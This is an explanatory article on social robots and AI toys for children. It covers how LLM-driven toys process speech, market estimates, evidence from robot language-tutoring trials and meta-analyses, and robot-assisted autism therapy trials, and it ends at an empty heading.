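# Social robots for children: teaching, companionship, therapy and the ethical questions

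## What social robots for children are and how they work

A social robot is a physical device that interacts with people through speech, gesture or expression and takes a social role. Those for children usually act as tutors, companions or therapists' aids, and they range from walking humanoids to stuffed rabbits with microphones inside. Since about 2023, many have run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that generate replies instead of picking them from a script.

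Researchers disagree about how much a machine must do to count as a social robot. Markelius (2024), in *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, requires a body, high-level dialogue, the ability to keep up relationships, non-verbal cues, a distinctive character, and the capacity to express and perceive emotion. Few products for children meet all of these criteria. The international standard for robots, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, defines a robot as a programmed mechanism that moves, handles or positions things with some autonomy. A plush animal that only talks would not meet that definition, but it counts as a social robot because it takes a social role in a child's life. Such a device is an AI toy, which is often a plush animal or small robot, with a built-in chatbot that holds open conversation.

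Social robots for children range from humanoids used in research to talking toys. Atuhurra (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed more than 250 papers from a leading conference between 2020 and 2023 and found that two humanoids, NAO and Pepper, appeared regularly. NAO, from SoftBank Robotics, has speech recognition, face recognition and a repertoire of gestures. Desktop robots such as Jibo are simpler and stay where an adult puts them. Among the toys, the American company Curio sells three talking plush characters called Grem, Grok and Gabbo. BubblePal, a Chinese product, is a frosted bubble that clips onto a toy the child already owns and starts a conversation when squeezed. Zhang (2025), in *China's Booming AI Toy Industry Faces Shakeout Soon, Experts Predict*, reports, citing an industry association in Shenzhen, that the core chip module for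 such toys can cost as little as 20 yuan, under three dollars.

### Tutor, companion, therapy aid

Tutor robots teach children a skill, so researchers can test a child before and after the lessons. Atuhurra's survey includes NAO robots that teach mathematics and handwriting in the Kazakh alphabet, and a robot called Luka that teaches toddlers to read.

A robot used as a therapy aid helps a child work toward a goal that a clinician has set, usually with an adult present. Autism is a major focus, and a common goal is joint attention, which means sharing attention to an object with another person, for example by following their gaze.

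Companion robots are harder to judge than teaching robots because a school test can't measure companionship. Makers can count minutes of use, but a lonely child and a contented one might use a robot for the same amount of time. Most AI toys are primarily companions. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) identifies three features that their makers advertise: open-ended spoken dialogue, memory from one session to the next, and replies that adapt to the particular child. The same toy may be sold as both a learning aid and a friend.

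### Where the words come from

A robot's words can come from three sources, and much of the evidence about children and robots depends on which source the researchers used.

A scripted robot speaks lines that people wrote in advance. In the usual design, as Atuhurra describes it, one module turns speech into text, a second guesses the speaker's intent, a third selects the response and a fourth speaks it. If a child says "read me a story", the second module labels the request something like "wants story" and the third looks up what comes next. Mattel's Hello Barbie, an earlier talking doll, worked within similar constraints. Children soon say things that no writer foresaw, but an adult has read every line the robot can speak before any child hears it.

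A person controls a teleoperated robot, sometimes in secret. Researchers call the secret version "Wizard of Oz" control. In *Calling for Backup* (2026), a robot called Simon asked children questions about some videos. For some of the children, the hidden operator made Simon move on before they had finished answering, so that the researchers could see how they coped with rudeness. The method is useful for studying how children react to a robot's behavior, but it provides much less evidence about robots that a family could take home, because a person does the listening in a teleoperated session.

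The third source of a robot's lines is an LLM. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) describes TalBot, a robot that plays the word-guessing game Alias with preschoolers who have language difficulties. A scripted system needs the acceptable answers in advance, but an LLM can often work out from context which word a child meant, even if the child mispronounced it or the speech recogniser garbled it. The rules of Alias also help, because the model mostly has to decide whether somebody has said the right word, which is far easier than following free conversation. The drawback is that no adult has read the robot's lines before the child hears them.

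Products on sale often mix these methods. Dangol and colleagues found that Curio's LLM toys reverted mid-conversation to stock openers such as "What would you like to do today?"

### One exchange, step by step

In an invented example, four-year-old Hannah's tower of blocks falls over, and she tells her plush rabbit, "I'm sad. My tower broke." Her mother calls from across the room, "Tell Bunny what happened."

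A talking toy needs a rule for when to listen. *Trouble in toyland*, an online summary of tests by the American consumer group PIRG, describes three approaches. Curio's Grok waited for a wake word, a set phrase that switches on the recording, and then recorded for about ten seconds after speech. The small robot Miko 3 recorded once someone had turned on its conversation mode. A teddy bear called Kumma listened all the time and sometimes joined conversations that had nothing to do with it. A wake word requires a four-year-old to remember and pronounce a set phrase, but a toy that listens constantly, like Hannah's rabbit, picks up everything said in the room, including what her mother says.

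Next, speech recognition turns the sound into text. It works poorly on small children, who speak unclearly, and Hannah's "I'm sad" comes out as "I'm Sam". In a similar case in London, a three-year-old told Gabbo "I'm sad". According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, the toy misheard and replied that it was "a happy little bot". The same researchers saw the toy mistake parents' voices for the child's. Telling speakers apart is a separate task called diarization, which *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) lists as future work for a robot that talks with parent and child together. Hannah's rabbit can't do it. The text passed on is, in effect, "I'm Sam, my tower broke, tell Bunny what happened." Her wobbling voice is lost unless the maker has added some form of emotion detection.

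The software now joins this text to a system prompt, a set of instructions that the child never hears. The rabbit's prompt might describe a cheerful friend who gives short answers to children aged three to seven. This prompt is often the main difference between the toy and a chatbot for adults. Futurism reported that PIRG's testers signed up with AI companies as developers and built a chatbot imitating a teddy bear on three platforms, in under fifteen minutes each. Some makers do more, such as BubblePal's, which combines general-purpose models with specialist ones for children, according to Xinhua's *AI-powered toys entering Chinese children's playrooms* (2026).

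The toy's memory consists of notes from earlier conversations, which the software adds to the prompt at the same point. Zhang found buyers complaining that the advertised long-term memory was missing and that the toys kept repeating the same stories. When the memory does work, it can store mistakes. Hannah's rabbit now has a note that her name is Sam, so it will greet her as Sam tomorrow.

The model then produces a reply one fragment of text at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. For Hannah, it generates, "Hi Sam! Let's build a new tower. What colour blocks do you like?"

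All this takes time. People in conversation usually take their turn within about 300 milliseconds, according to *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots*, and a longer silence is hard for a child to interpret. One girl in Dangol's sessions asked a Curio toy for a story and got either nothing or a stock opening line, so she shook it, asked "Are you awake now?" and eventually decided it did not work. Streaming the reply shortens the wait because the voice can start while the model is still generating the rest. A smaller model would answer faster but handle a narrower range of things a child might say.

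Before the rabbit speaks, filters may check the text for unsuitable content. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that two toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on in PIRG's 2026 tests. Filtering is also harder when the toy responds quickly. If it starts speaking before the model has finished the sentence, the filter has to approve the beginning without having seen the end. A filter for bad content would not catch the mistake in Hannah's reply, which is friendly and clean but answers the wrong child about the wrong thing.

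Finally, the robot replies in a synthetic voice, with whatever movement its body allows. NAO can gesture, but a plush rabbit may have no moving parts. When Hannah says, "No, I'm *sad*," the rabbit is still talking and carries on. Dangol and colleagues observed similar problems when eight children aged six to eleven used Curio's toys. The phrase "go to sleep" switched the toy off, but one boy tried "go to bed", then "can you go to bed for like two seconds", and it kept talking each time. He said afterwards that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". These children struggled to interrupt the toys even with trained adults beside them, so a four-year-old alone is unlikely to manage it.

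### What a body adds

A smart speaker can do nearly everything in that chain without a robot's body. To explain what the body adds, Markelius points to the *embodiment hypothesis*, the idea that a robot's physical presence makes communication richer and strengthens people's sense of a social encounter. A review she cites found significant effects of embodiment in almost every study it covered. Other work she cites links a robot's presence and appearance to greater enjoyment and greater compliance. Greater compliance is useful in a reading lesson but more troubling if the robot is selling something.

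The benefit for learning is less certain. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an LLM robot that tells stories to preschoolers, cites an experiment in which children aged four to six learned about as much from a robot as from an adult or a tablet over two sessions, though they strongly preferred the robot. In a two-month comparison, a robot programme led to better storytelling and word recognition than a tablet programme. A physical body seems to make children like a robot quickly, but any improvement in learning may take longer to appear.

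It also raises expectations that the machine cannot meet. One child in Dangol's sessions tickled a toy's toes and was disappointed that it did not laugh. Another found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12".

### Why children treat objects as alive

Children were inclined to see a mind in their toys long before toys had electronics. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget used the term animism for young children's habit of crediting lifeless things with life and awareness. A child may believe, for example, that the sun knows where it is going. Anthropomorphism is the narrower habit, which adults share, of attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. Gökçe Şahin, writing for the Technical University of Munich's institute for AI ethics, argues that the developing mental skills that underlie animism may also lead young users to see LLM tools as more human.

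A child playing with an ordinary doll supplies its voice and, at some level, knows it. A talking toy has its own voice, and its answers depend on what the child has just said, as a person's would. The children in Dangol's study asked for the toy's name, birthday and favourite number. One asked whether it had a phone number, "So it can talk to us whenever they want."

The children's behaviour does not settle what they believed. Emily Goodacre, one of the Cambridge researchers, acknowledged that the hugs and kisses her team saw might simply reflect vivid imaginations. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that the tendency also varies.

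### How big the market is

The best available market figures come from China and need to be treated with caution. *China to Promote AI Toys, Hike Safety Standards to Protect Kids* (Zhu, 2025) reports that China's industry ministry put the country's AI toy market at 24.6 billion yuan (about $3.5 billion) in 2024 and forecast 29 billion for 2025. *消息称“AI玩具”赛道火热* (2026), published by the technology site IT之家 in October 2026, gives the 2025 market size as 29 billion yuan, citing ministry data, with 34.2 billion expected for 2026.

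The 2025 figure matches the earlier forecast, and both yearly increases are 18 per cent, so the series looks more like a projection than a count. It also covers more than children's toys. The ministry says that AI toys now sell to every age group, as 梁 reported in *人工智能赋能玩具行业 机构扎堆调研八家公司* for China's Securities Times. Total Chinese toy sales were 97.85 billion yuan in 2024, so the ministry's number would make AI toys a quarter of the trade, which is hard to believe if they are only talking plush animals. AI toy sales on the shopping site Taobao grew by more than 1,600 per cent in 2025, and a category growing that fast cannot make up most of a market growing by 18 per cent.

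TechRepublic's *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up* (2026) repeats an estimate that about 22 million AI toys were sold worldwide in 2025, which does not fit the 29 billion yuan figure either. Even if Chinese buyers had bought all of them, 29 billion yuan would work out to about 1,300 yuan per toy, while Huawei's popular model costs 399 yuan. The two estimates must measure different things.

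Smaller figures are more reliable. BubblePal's maker says it has sold more than 300,000 units. In the United States, Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) found that nearly half of parents had bought an AI toy or considered buying one. One Taobao shop owner told Zhang that return rates had started as high as 40 per cent before falling below 20. Supply may now tighten. Ulanoff (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, that Amazon is removing many of these products and introducing stricter safety checks for the rest.

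## Robots as language tutors: L2TOR and ELLA

Vocabulary is one of the easier effects of a robot tutor to measure, because researchers can count the words a child knows before and after the lessons. L2TOR tested a scripted robot in a large, careful trial. ELLA, seven years later, used an LLM to allow much freer conversation, but it was tested on ten children with no comparison group.

### The L2TOR trial

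The "L2" in L2TOR stands for "second language". Vogt, van den Berghe and colleagues (2019) reported the L2TOR project's main trial in *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots*. In the trial, a NAO robot taught English words to 194 Dutch-speaking children aged about five and a half. The trial predates LLMs, and the robot did not understand anything the children said.

The researchers randomly assigned the children to four groups. One group played language games on a tablet while NAO crouched beside them, pointed at the screen and acted out each English word with its arms. A second group had the same robot and games, but the robot only pointed. A third played the games on the tablet with no robot in sight. The remaining children got no lessons and danced with the robot three times, which let the researchers measure how much English children pick up anyway.

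The course covered 34 words for numbers, sizes, positions and movements, such as "fewer", "behind" and "climbing". Six lessons introduced five or six words each, and a seventh reviewed them all. Children had about two lessons a week, each lasting 15 to 20 minutes, and each new word came up at least ten times in the lesson that introduced it. In the opening lesson, set in a zoo, the robot asked the child in Dutch to put a monkey in its cage on the screen and then to touch it. A recorded native speaker said "one monkey", and the robot asked the child to repeat "one".

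At that point, an experimenter sitting behind the child clicked a button when they heard a sound, because software could not reliably detect even whether a five-year-old had spoken. The robot then praised the child, whether or not the word was right.

The scores below come from *Individual Differences in Children's (Language) Learning Skills* (2021), a second analysis of the same trial that covers 193 of the children.

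| Group | English words translated into Dutch, before (of 34) | 1–2 days after | 2–4 weeks after | Pictures matched to English words, 1–2 days after (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that pointed and acted out words | 3.4 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 29.4 |
| Robot that only pointed | 3.6 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 29.5 |
| Tablet alone | 4.0 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 29.5 |
| Dancing, no lessons | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 25.0 |

The lessons had a modest effect. Children who took them could translate about four more words than before, and those who danced instead could translate about one more, so some two hours of teaching account for roughly three words. Guessing alone would score 18 on the picture test, so its results look more impressive than they are. Vogt and colleagues point out that young children do badly on translation tests in other studies too. They suspect, but did not test, that a human tutor who stuck to the same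 script would have got similar results.

### A robot beside a tablet, against a tablet

The tablet group makes the trial informative because the children in it could not see the robot or its movements, but everything else was kept the same. The researchers hid a working NAO in a large bag, let it run the same program and played its voice through the tablet's speakers. Vogt and colleagues had predicted that the robot would teach more words, and they registered this prediction before collecting any data, so they couldn't quietly change the question after seeing the results.

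The two robot groups averaged 7.7 words just after the course and the tablet group 7.9. Researchers usually express such a gap as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Here *d* is about −0.05, close to zero. With groups of this size, the margin of error is roughly a third of a standard deviation, so the trial rules out a medium or large advantage for the robot, but not a small one.

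The trial compared a tablet game with a robot next to it to a tablet game without one. The children in the robot groups needed the tablet because the robot could neither hear them nor see what they did, and the experimenters noticed that all the children mostly attended to the screen. The result is enough for a school to decide against buying robots of that generation, because the tablet is much cheaper. It is weaker evidence about robots that children can talk to, so it doesn't show that robots in general are no better than tablets.

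Acting out the words did not help either, which surprised the team because gestures by human teachers do help. NAO's hands may be part of the reason. Each has three fingers that move only together, so the robot signed "two" by showing the back of its hand and "three" by showing the palm, and the child saw this from an angle. The robot also repeated the gesture every time it said the word, which slowed the lessons down.

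Average results can hide the fact that a robot helps some children and hinders others. *Individual Differences in Children's (Language) Learning Skills* predicted that the robot would help weaker language learners most. It did help children with a poor memory for the sounds of words, but it also helped children who already had large Dutch vocabularies, while those with small vocabularies did better with the tablet alone. This pattern appeared in the translation tests but not in the picture test, so it is weak grounds for choosing a robot for a particular child.

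### Taking the tablet away

Konijn, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Social Robots for (Second) Language Learning in (Migrant) Primary School Children*, removed the tablet from the robot's lessons because they thought it was the problem. Their 63 pupils, aged four to six, attended two Dutch schools, and most had parents with a migration background. Once a week for three weeks, a NAO robot or an iPad read each child a story of about ten minutes that contained the words to learn. The iPad asked the child to tap the right picture, while the robot asked the child to point to it on a sheet of paper.

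This time, children who had the robot gained more words over time than those with the iPad, and they were more engaged and enjoyed themselves more. It made hardly any difference overall whether the robot behaved warmly, using the child's name and saying goodbye, or stuck to the task. The groups were small, with 20 to 23 children each, and an experimenter behind the child again helped the robot by backing up its speech recognition. The study is therefore good evidence for direct conversation with a robot-shaped device, but weaker evidence that the robot could manage that conversation on its own.

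Hearing is still the robots' weak point in 2026. In *Yeah, I Can Play That*, Eggers and Sievers (2026) took Pepper, a 120-centimetre humanoid robot, to a daycare centre in Lübeck to make music with children aged three to six. They considered using an LLM but chose a fixed script. In one activity, Pepper played rhythms for the children to copy on claves, a pair of wooden sticks. In another, it played music while they moved around the room with scarves and balloons. After each rhythm, it asked whether they wanted to repeat the exercise or go on.

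Pepper's speech recognition is unreliable with children, and a group of six to ten will give several answers at once. Eggers and Sievers therefore asked only yes-or-no questions and put a green "yes" button and a red "no" button on the tablet on Pepper's chest. The buttons let the robot register answers reliably, but they limit children to yes or no.

The researchers admit that their findings are thin. They made two visits and took field notes, but did not count anything. They thought the children joined in most when Pepper played songs and let them move freely, and less when it gave instructions. They hope to find out whether a robot can help children develop *audiation*, the ability to hear music inwardly, but they have not measured it yet.

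### ELLA: stories made to order

Antony and colleagues built ELLA (Early Language Learning Agent) for children aged four to six to use at home. The small robot has a moving head, two arms and an animated face, and it teaches words in the child's own language by telling stories.

Parents choose four words that their child does not know and supply themes the child likes. For each story, OpenAI's GPT-5 model takes one word and one theme and writes about 200 words with a beginning, a conflict and a resolution. Its instructions are to use the word at least three times, show its meaning through the plot and explain it in simple terms. A second GPT-5 step adds three questions. The first asks whether the child liked the story, the second asks what happened in it, and the third prompts the child to use the new word about their own life. Four-year-old Sarah, whose parents had chosen "gumption", heard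 about a pink axolotl who used gumption to race bubbles.

An LLM writes ELLA's stories and prepared questions in advance. The researchers read all of them before a child heard them and cut requests such as one for a boy to demonstrate a somersault. In the conversation after the story, another LLM improvises follow-up questions from the child's answers, and a filter checks them as they are generated. The system limits this improvisation, its riskiest part, to a few turns on a known topic, which makes it much safer than an open-ended chat but also narrower. The robot still misunderstood Sarah when she told it to hold on while she fetched her toy axolotl, answering, "I see you're thinking about Lottie's gumption."

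Feedback from families led to major design changes. The researchers interviewed seven parents and five educators, then tried prototypes in twelve home workshops. The early robot took about ten seconds to reply, and several children found it "scary" and gave their answers to an adult instead. The team sped up the replies, added brighter colours and a plush covering, and let each child pick a faceplate. They also shortened the stories from about 350 words with three new terms to 200 words with one. The questions had interrupted the plot and confused the children, so the team moved them to the end.

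Ten children then kept ELLA for eight days. On average they used it on 5.9 days and heard 13.9 stories of nearly six minutes each, but one child heard four stories and another thirty. Parents kept diaries, the robot recorded the sessions, and the researchers interviewed everyone at the end. The children gained 2.6 words out of four on a picture test given before and after, which had one item for each of the four words. In the second half of the week they also spoke about one more word per turn, but the researchers had told families that full sentences would help the robot understand.

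Eight of the nine children who answered said that they liked or loved ELLA. The exception, a boy called Andrew, said "she doesn't want to talk to me" after the robot misheard his request for another story and said goodbye. An adult would recognise this as a malfunction, but a four-year-old may feel rejected, which matters for any robot that a child treats as a companion.

### What ten children and no comparison can't show

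A gain of 2.6 words out of four is a real change, but no one can say how much of it ELLA caused. In the Dutch trial, the children who danced and had no lessons still learned a word of English. The children who used ELLA had much more help outside the sessions. Their parents had picked the words, so they knew what to listen for, and some practised them with their children. One of Sarah's parents paused a bedtime book to ask what you call trying again and again, and she answered "perseverance" and "gumption". Seven of the ten children already had reading time every day.

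Repetition is the other possible explanation for the children's word learning. Each story used its word about seven times, so a typical child heard each of the four words some 25 times in eight days. A parent or an audiobook reading the same stories might have worked just as well. The study had no comparison group of that kind, so it can't separate the robot's effect from that of the stories or the attention that a research project brings into a home.

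The test also leaves some doubt about how much the children learned. At the start they recognised an average of only 0.2 of their four words. If each item offered four pictures, like the standard vocabulary test it was modelled on, guessing would have got one word right on average. Children who gave no answer the first time and guessed the second would therefore seem to have learned something. Antony and colleagues also didn't test the children again later, so the children may not have remembered the words for long.

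Parents could have chosen eight words, and the researchers could have picked four of them at random for the stories. After a test on all eight, the scores on the other four would have shown how many words each child learned without ELLA. This design needs no extra families, but testing whether a robot teaches better than a book would require a second group.

### What the pooled evidence adds

Individual trials like these give conflicting results, so researchers pool them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. In *Social robots for education*, Belpaeme, Kennedy and colleagues (2018) concluded that robots had matched human tutors on restricted tasks, largely because of the robots' physical presence. In a later chapter for the OECD, Belpaeme gives the review's pooled learning gain as *d* = 0.70. He compares this with 0.79 for human tutoring and 0.76 for the best tutoring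 software, both measured against ordinary class teaching.

Those figures look like a near tie, and they flatter the robots, because an effect size depends on what the robot is up against. De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*, separated the comparisons. They gathered 146 studies of people of all ages, 78 of which had a control group:

| The robot compared with | Average effect (*d*) |
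|---|---|
| No teaching | 0.75 |
| An unrelated activity | 0.38 |
| A human teacher | 0.31 |
| A tablet, computer or other virtual interface | 0.20 |

So a robot is a lot better than nothing and perhaps slightly better than a screen. The screen figure is consistent with the Dutch trial, which was too small to detect an advantage of 0.20. De Winter and colleagues also calculated the average change from before to after the lessons, which was 1.08, but the control groups improved too in nearly all the studies. A study like ELLA's measures this kind of before-and-after change, which is far larger than any advantage found against a comparison group.

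The effect was 0.88 when the robot worked alongside a human teacher and −0.06 when it replaced the teacher. De Winter and colleagues take this to mean that robots do best as assistants that run drills and quizzes while the teacher handles the rest. That seems plausible, but these studies can't rule out that adding something other than a robot to the class would have worked as well. Some designers have reached the same view by asking teachers. *You've got a friend in me* (2026) presents Maple, a table-top robot designed to give newcomer children low-pressure English practice while a human tutor stays in charge, but no child has used it yet.

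There are reasons to think these averages are slightly too high. De Winter and colleagues gave every study equal weight regardless of size and included some without random assignment. The average effect was 0.17 in European studies and 0.53 in studies from elsewhere, and the gap remained after they accounted for the type of comparison. They also had an LLM score how positively each paper described its robot, and the more positive papers reported larger effects. This could be spin, or researchers may simply write more positively about good results. The review's search ended in September 2024, too early to include studies of robots like ELLA.

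*Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer analysis that includes some generative robots, though it covers social and emotional skills instead of schoolwork. It pooled 66 studies and found an average effect of 0.32, with very large differences between studies. The average effect was 0.47 for robots with generative AI and 0.31 for the others, but only 13 of the 166 results came from generative robots, so chance could easily explain the gap. When the robot acted as a peer or companion, the average was also 0.32, but the uncertainty range included no effect.

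### The novelty effect

Almost all of this evidence comes from children who had only just met a robot. The novelty effect is extra interest or learning that fades once the robot is no longer new. It can raise results because an excited child tries harder, but Vogt and colleagues note that it can also lower them, because a child who is staring at the robot isn't thinking about the word being taught, such as "behind". They cite an earlier two-week field trial in which most of the children lost interest.

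Within eight days, several parents in the ELLA study saw their children's excitement drop as the words and the structure of the stories became familiar. Sarah's parent said that with daily use "she got bored and she got frustrated". Others wanted more stories than the robot had. In Lübeck, the robot visited twice and was as tall as some of the children, so its novelty almost certainly affected how they responded.

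Researchers often try to make the robot less novel to children before a study begins. The L2TOR team introduced the robot to whole classes with a dance, and Konijn and colleagues gave their pupils a long introduction to NAO. Konijn's team did not introduce the iPad, reasoning that children already knew tablets, so any remaining excitement about the robot would have favoured it. Such excitement is a serious alternative explanation for their result, because each child had only three sessions.

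To rule out a novelty effect, researchers would need to randomly assign children to a robot or a tablet with identical lessons, continue the lessons for months and test everyone several times. A lead that came from the robot's novelty would shrink over time, so one that held steady or grew would point to another cause. Each L2TOR lesson ended with a short test that could have shown how the lead changed over three or four weeks, but the published analyses left those tests out.

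Robots have rarely been reliable enough for a study like that. *The use of social robots in classrooms*, a review of 23 field studies from 2000 to 2020, describes how hard it was to sustain long-term interaction with a robot working largely on its own. The Dutch trial needed an experimenter in the room for every lesson. ELLA ran for eight days in family homes with no researcher present, so a trial lasting a school term is now more realistic.

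## Robots in therapy: autism trials and a hospital teddy bear

Autism researchers have done more than language teachers to find out which effects last once a robot is no longer new. One team left a robot in family homes for a month, and another tested children three months after their final session. Their task is also harder in one respect, because a child who learns to follow a robot's gaze may still not follow his mother's, whereas he could use a word learned from a robot, such as "gumption", with anybody.

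Autism is a developmental condition that affects how a person communicates and relates to others. Autistic people often also have strong routines and intense interests. The condition varies widely. One child may talk fluently but struggle to keep a conversation going, while another may not speak at all.

### Why therapists tried robots

Many autistic children find it difficult when people are unpredictable. A teacher who says "well done" twice will change her tone and her face in between, while a robot can repeat a simple cue in exactly the same way each time. Van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*, give this as one reason for trying robots, and add that autistic children may pay more attention to a robot than to a human trainer.

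Behavioural therapy also takes a lot of one-to-one time, and much of it is repetitive enough to script. Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues (2020) describe the main method, applied behaviour analysis, in *The DREAM Dataset*. The therapist gives an instruction, waits for the child's response and rewards a correct one. If the child does not respond correctly, the therapist demonstrates or prompts.

David, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*, chose to train joint attention, imitation and turn-taking because they regard these skills as building blocks for later development. Without joint attention, for example, a toddler may not look where someone is pointing when they say "dog", and may miss the chance to learn the word.

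### One session

DREAM, the European project behind David's trials, tested robot therapy on young children in Romania. In the set-up Billing and colleagues describe, a child aged three to six sits at a table opposite a NAO robot, with a touch screen between them for some games. One therapist sits at the side of the table. Another, the supervisor, sits behind the child and monitors the software.

In a joint attention game, the screen shows several pictures. NAO looks at one of them, points to it and says "look". Cameras on the table track the child's head and eyes, and software estimates whether the child has looked at the right picture. If so, NAO praises the child, and if not, it suggests another try. After a third miss, the therapist steps in to help. The supervisor can correct the robot if the software misreads the child, so the game doesn't test how well the software reads a child's engagement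 on its own.

The game gets harder as NAO gives fewer cues. At the next level it points and looks without speaking, and at the last it only looks. In the imitation games, the child copies NAO playing with a toy car, then waving goodbye, and finally holding a hand in a meaningless position. In the turn-taking games, the child and NAO sort objects, continue patterns or choose favourite things on the screen. The child earns praise for not touching the screen during NAO's turn.

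This robot falls between a scripted and a teleoperated one. People wrote its lines, software chooses among them, and a therapist can overrule the choice.

### The DREAM trials

David and colleagues ran two randomised controlled trials. The first had 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years, who attended 12 clinic sessions, two a week. Some worked with the robot NAO and the rest with a human partner who followed the same script. Both groups had equivalent results, but the children with the robot were significantly more engaged.

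The second trial moved out of the clinic, using a simpler, portable set-up suitable for schools and homes. Its 63 children, aged 5.9 on average, had only five sessions. Outcomes again matched those of standard treatment. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that children in this trial imitated better when facing a robot than when facing a person.

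These are large trials for the field. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, a review of earlier randomised trials, found samples of between 6 and 45 people, with a median of 24. Even so, two groups of about 35 leave a margin of error of nearly half a standard deviation, so a trial could miss it if the robot were somewhat better or worse than a therapist. The second trial is also a weak test of equivalence because five sessions may be too few for either treatment to have much effect, in which case the two would look alike even if one were better.

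According to The Star, David and colleagues acknowledge that neither trial included children who got no therapy. Four-year-olds with autism develop over the weeks of a study anyway, so no one can say how much of the improvement came from the sessions.

The Star reports that the researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact. A more engaged child is easier to work with, and parents may find it easier to keep bringing a child who enjoys the sessions. But the extra engagement in the first trial did not lead to better skills. David and colleagues also hope robots will reduce therapists' workload. In the clinic version that Billing and colleagues describe, the robot replaced one adult but needed another to supervise it, so it saved no staff time. The portable version is a better candidate for saving staff time.

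### A month of daily practice at home

In *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018) installed an early version of the desktop robot Jibo, beside a large touch screen, in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12. Every day for a month, with no researcher in the room, the robot ran a session of up to half an hour with the child and a caregiver, usually the mother. It operated autonomously for 127 hours in total.

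The robot began with a short story and then led three games. In one, called Rocket, the child built a rocket on the screen while the caregiver looked away. The child then had to describe it well enough for the caregiver to build the same one, which meant working out what the caregiver did not know. The software made a game harder when a child got more than 75 per cent right and easier when the score fell below 25 per cent. Between tasks, the robot looked at the child, then at the screen and then at the caregiver, in the hope that the child would look at the caregiver too.

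A researcher tested joint attention without the robot, playing with each child and offering six openings at natural moments, such as a greeting or a glance at something nearby. The nine children with usable scores averaged 16.9 a month before the robot arrived and 15.7 on its first day, so they had not improved in the month without it. On its last day they averaged 20.9, a large rise of more than one standard deviation.

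A month after the robot was removed, the average was 18.2. About half the gain had disappeared, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance with so few children. Scassellati and colleagues accept that the skills may deteriorate without continued support.

Scores were flat in the month beforehand, so school or ordinary development is unlikely to explain the rise. But the children also spent up to half an hour a day in structured play with a parent, and the study had no group that did this without a robot. The play alone might have achieved as much. The children had also taken the same kind of test twice before, and Scassellati and colleagues want future trials to control better for practice.

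The caregivers also noticed improvements, but their ratings are less convincing. On the first day, all 12 rated their child's eye contact with them three out of five, which suggests they were choosing a neutral starting point. On the last day, the average was 3.75.

Encouragingly, the novelty did not seem to wear off much. The children played for an average of 27 minutes in their first five sessions and 25 in their last five, although families had agreed to a daily session and may have kept going partly for that reason.

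### The Dutch trial, where the robot came out ahead

Pivotal response treatment is a behavioural therapy that starts from what the child wants. If a boy reaches for a ball, the therapist might hold on to it until he asks for it in whatever way he can, and then hand it over. Much of the work is teaching parents to do the same at home.

Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues randomly divided 73 autistic children aged three to eight into three groups. One group had 20 weekly sessions of this therapy, 14 of them with parent and child together. The second had the same programme, except that NAO led games for the first 15 minutes of each of the 14 joint sessions, while a therapist controlled its words and actions. The third had the clinic's usual care, which could include family therapy, social skills groups or medication.

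The table shows the share of children in each group who clearly improved, judged by four different measures.

| Measure | Therapy alone | Therapy with robot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social skills, rated by parents, 12 weeks after treatment | 12% | 50% | 20% |
| Social skills, rated by teachers, 12 weeks after treatment | 17% | 37% | 22% |
| Overall functioning, rated by psychiatrists, 12 weeks after treatment | 48% | 71% | 46% |
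| Severity of autism, scored by a clinician at the end of treatment | 14% | 64% | 22% |

The robot group did best on every measure, but only the differences in parents' ratings and severity scores were larger than chance would easily explain. The effect size for the parents' ratings was 0.88 against the same therapy without a robot and 0.87 against usual care. Parents knew which treatment their child was getting, but the clinicians who scored severity did not, so the severity result is the best single piece of evidence for a therapy robot in these trials.

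The robot group's lead in the parents' ratings was larger 12 weeks after treatment than at the end of it, whereas a novelty effect should have faded once the robot was gone.

One feature of the design could explain the whole pattern. For practical reasons, the team trained only one of the thirteen therapists to operate the robot, and she was a lead author of the study. If she was more skilled or enthusiastic than her colleagues, her patients would have improved more on every measure with or without NAO. Parents' skill does not seem to explain the improvement, since those in the robot group used the therapy's techniques correctly in 20 per cent of the video samples, against 36 per cent for those in the group without the robot. Each child also had at most three and a half hours with NAO, which is little time for so large an effect.

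Other trials have also found better results with a robot. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, a review, describes one in which 14 children had ten sessions of group therapy, and those whose group included the NAO robot improved more in understanding emotions. Hedrih (2025), in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*, reports another in which a robot group improved more than children who had comparable sessions with a human therapist. However, the two DREAM trials, which had more children in each group, found no difference in skills. A robot with a therapist beside it seems to work about as well as a therapist alone, and an advantage is possible but unproven. A Dutch-style trial with several robot operators would help to settle whether there is one.

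### Do the skills carry over to people?

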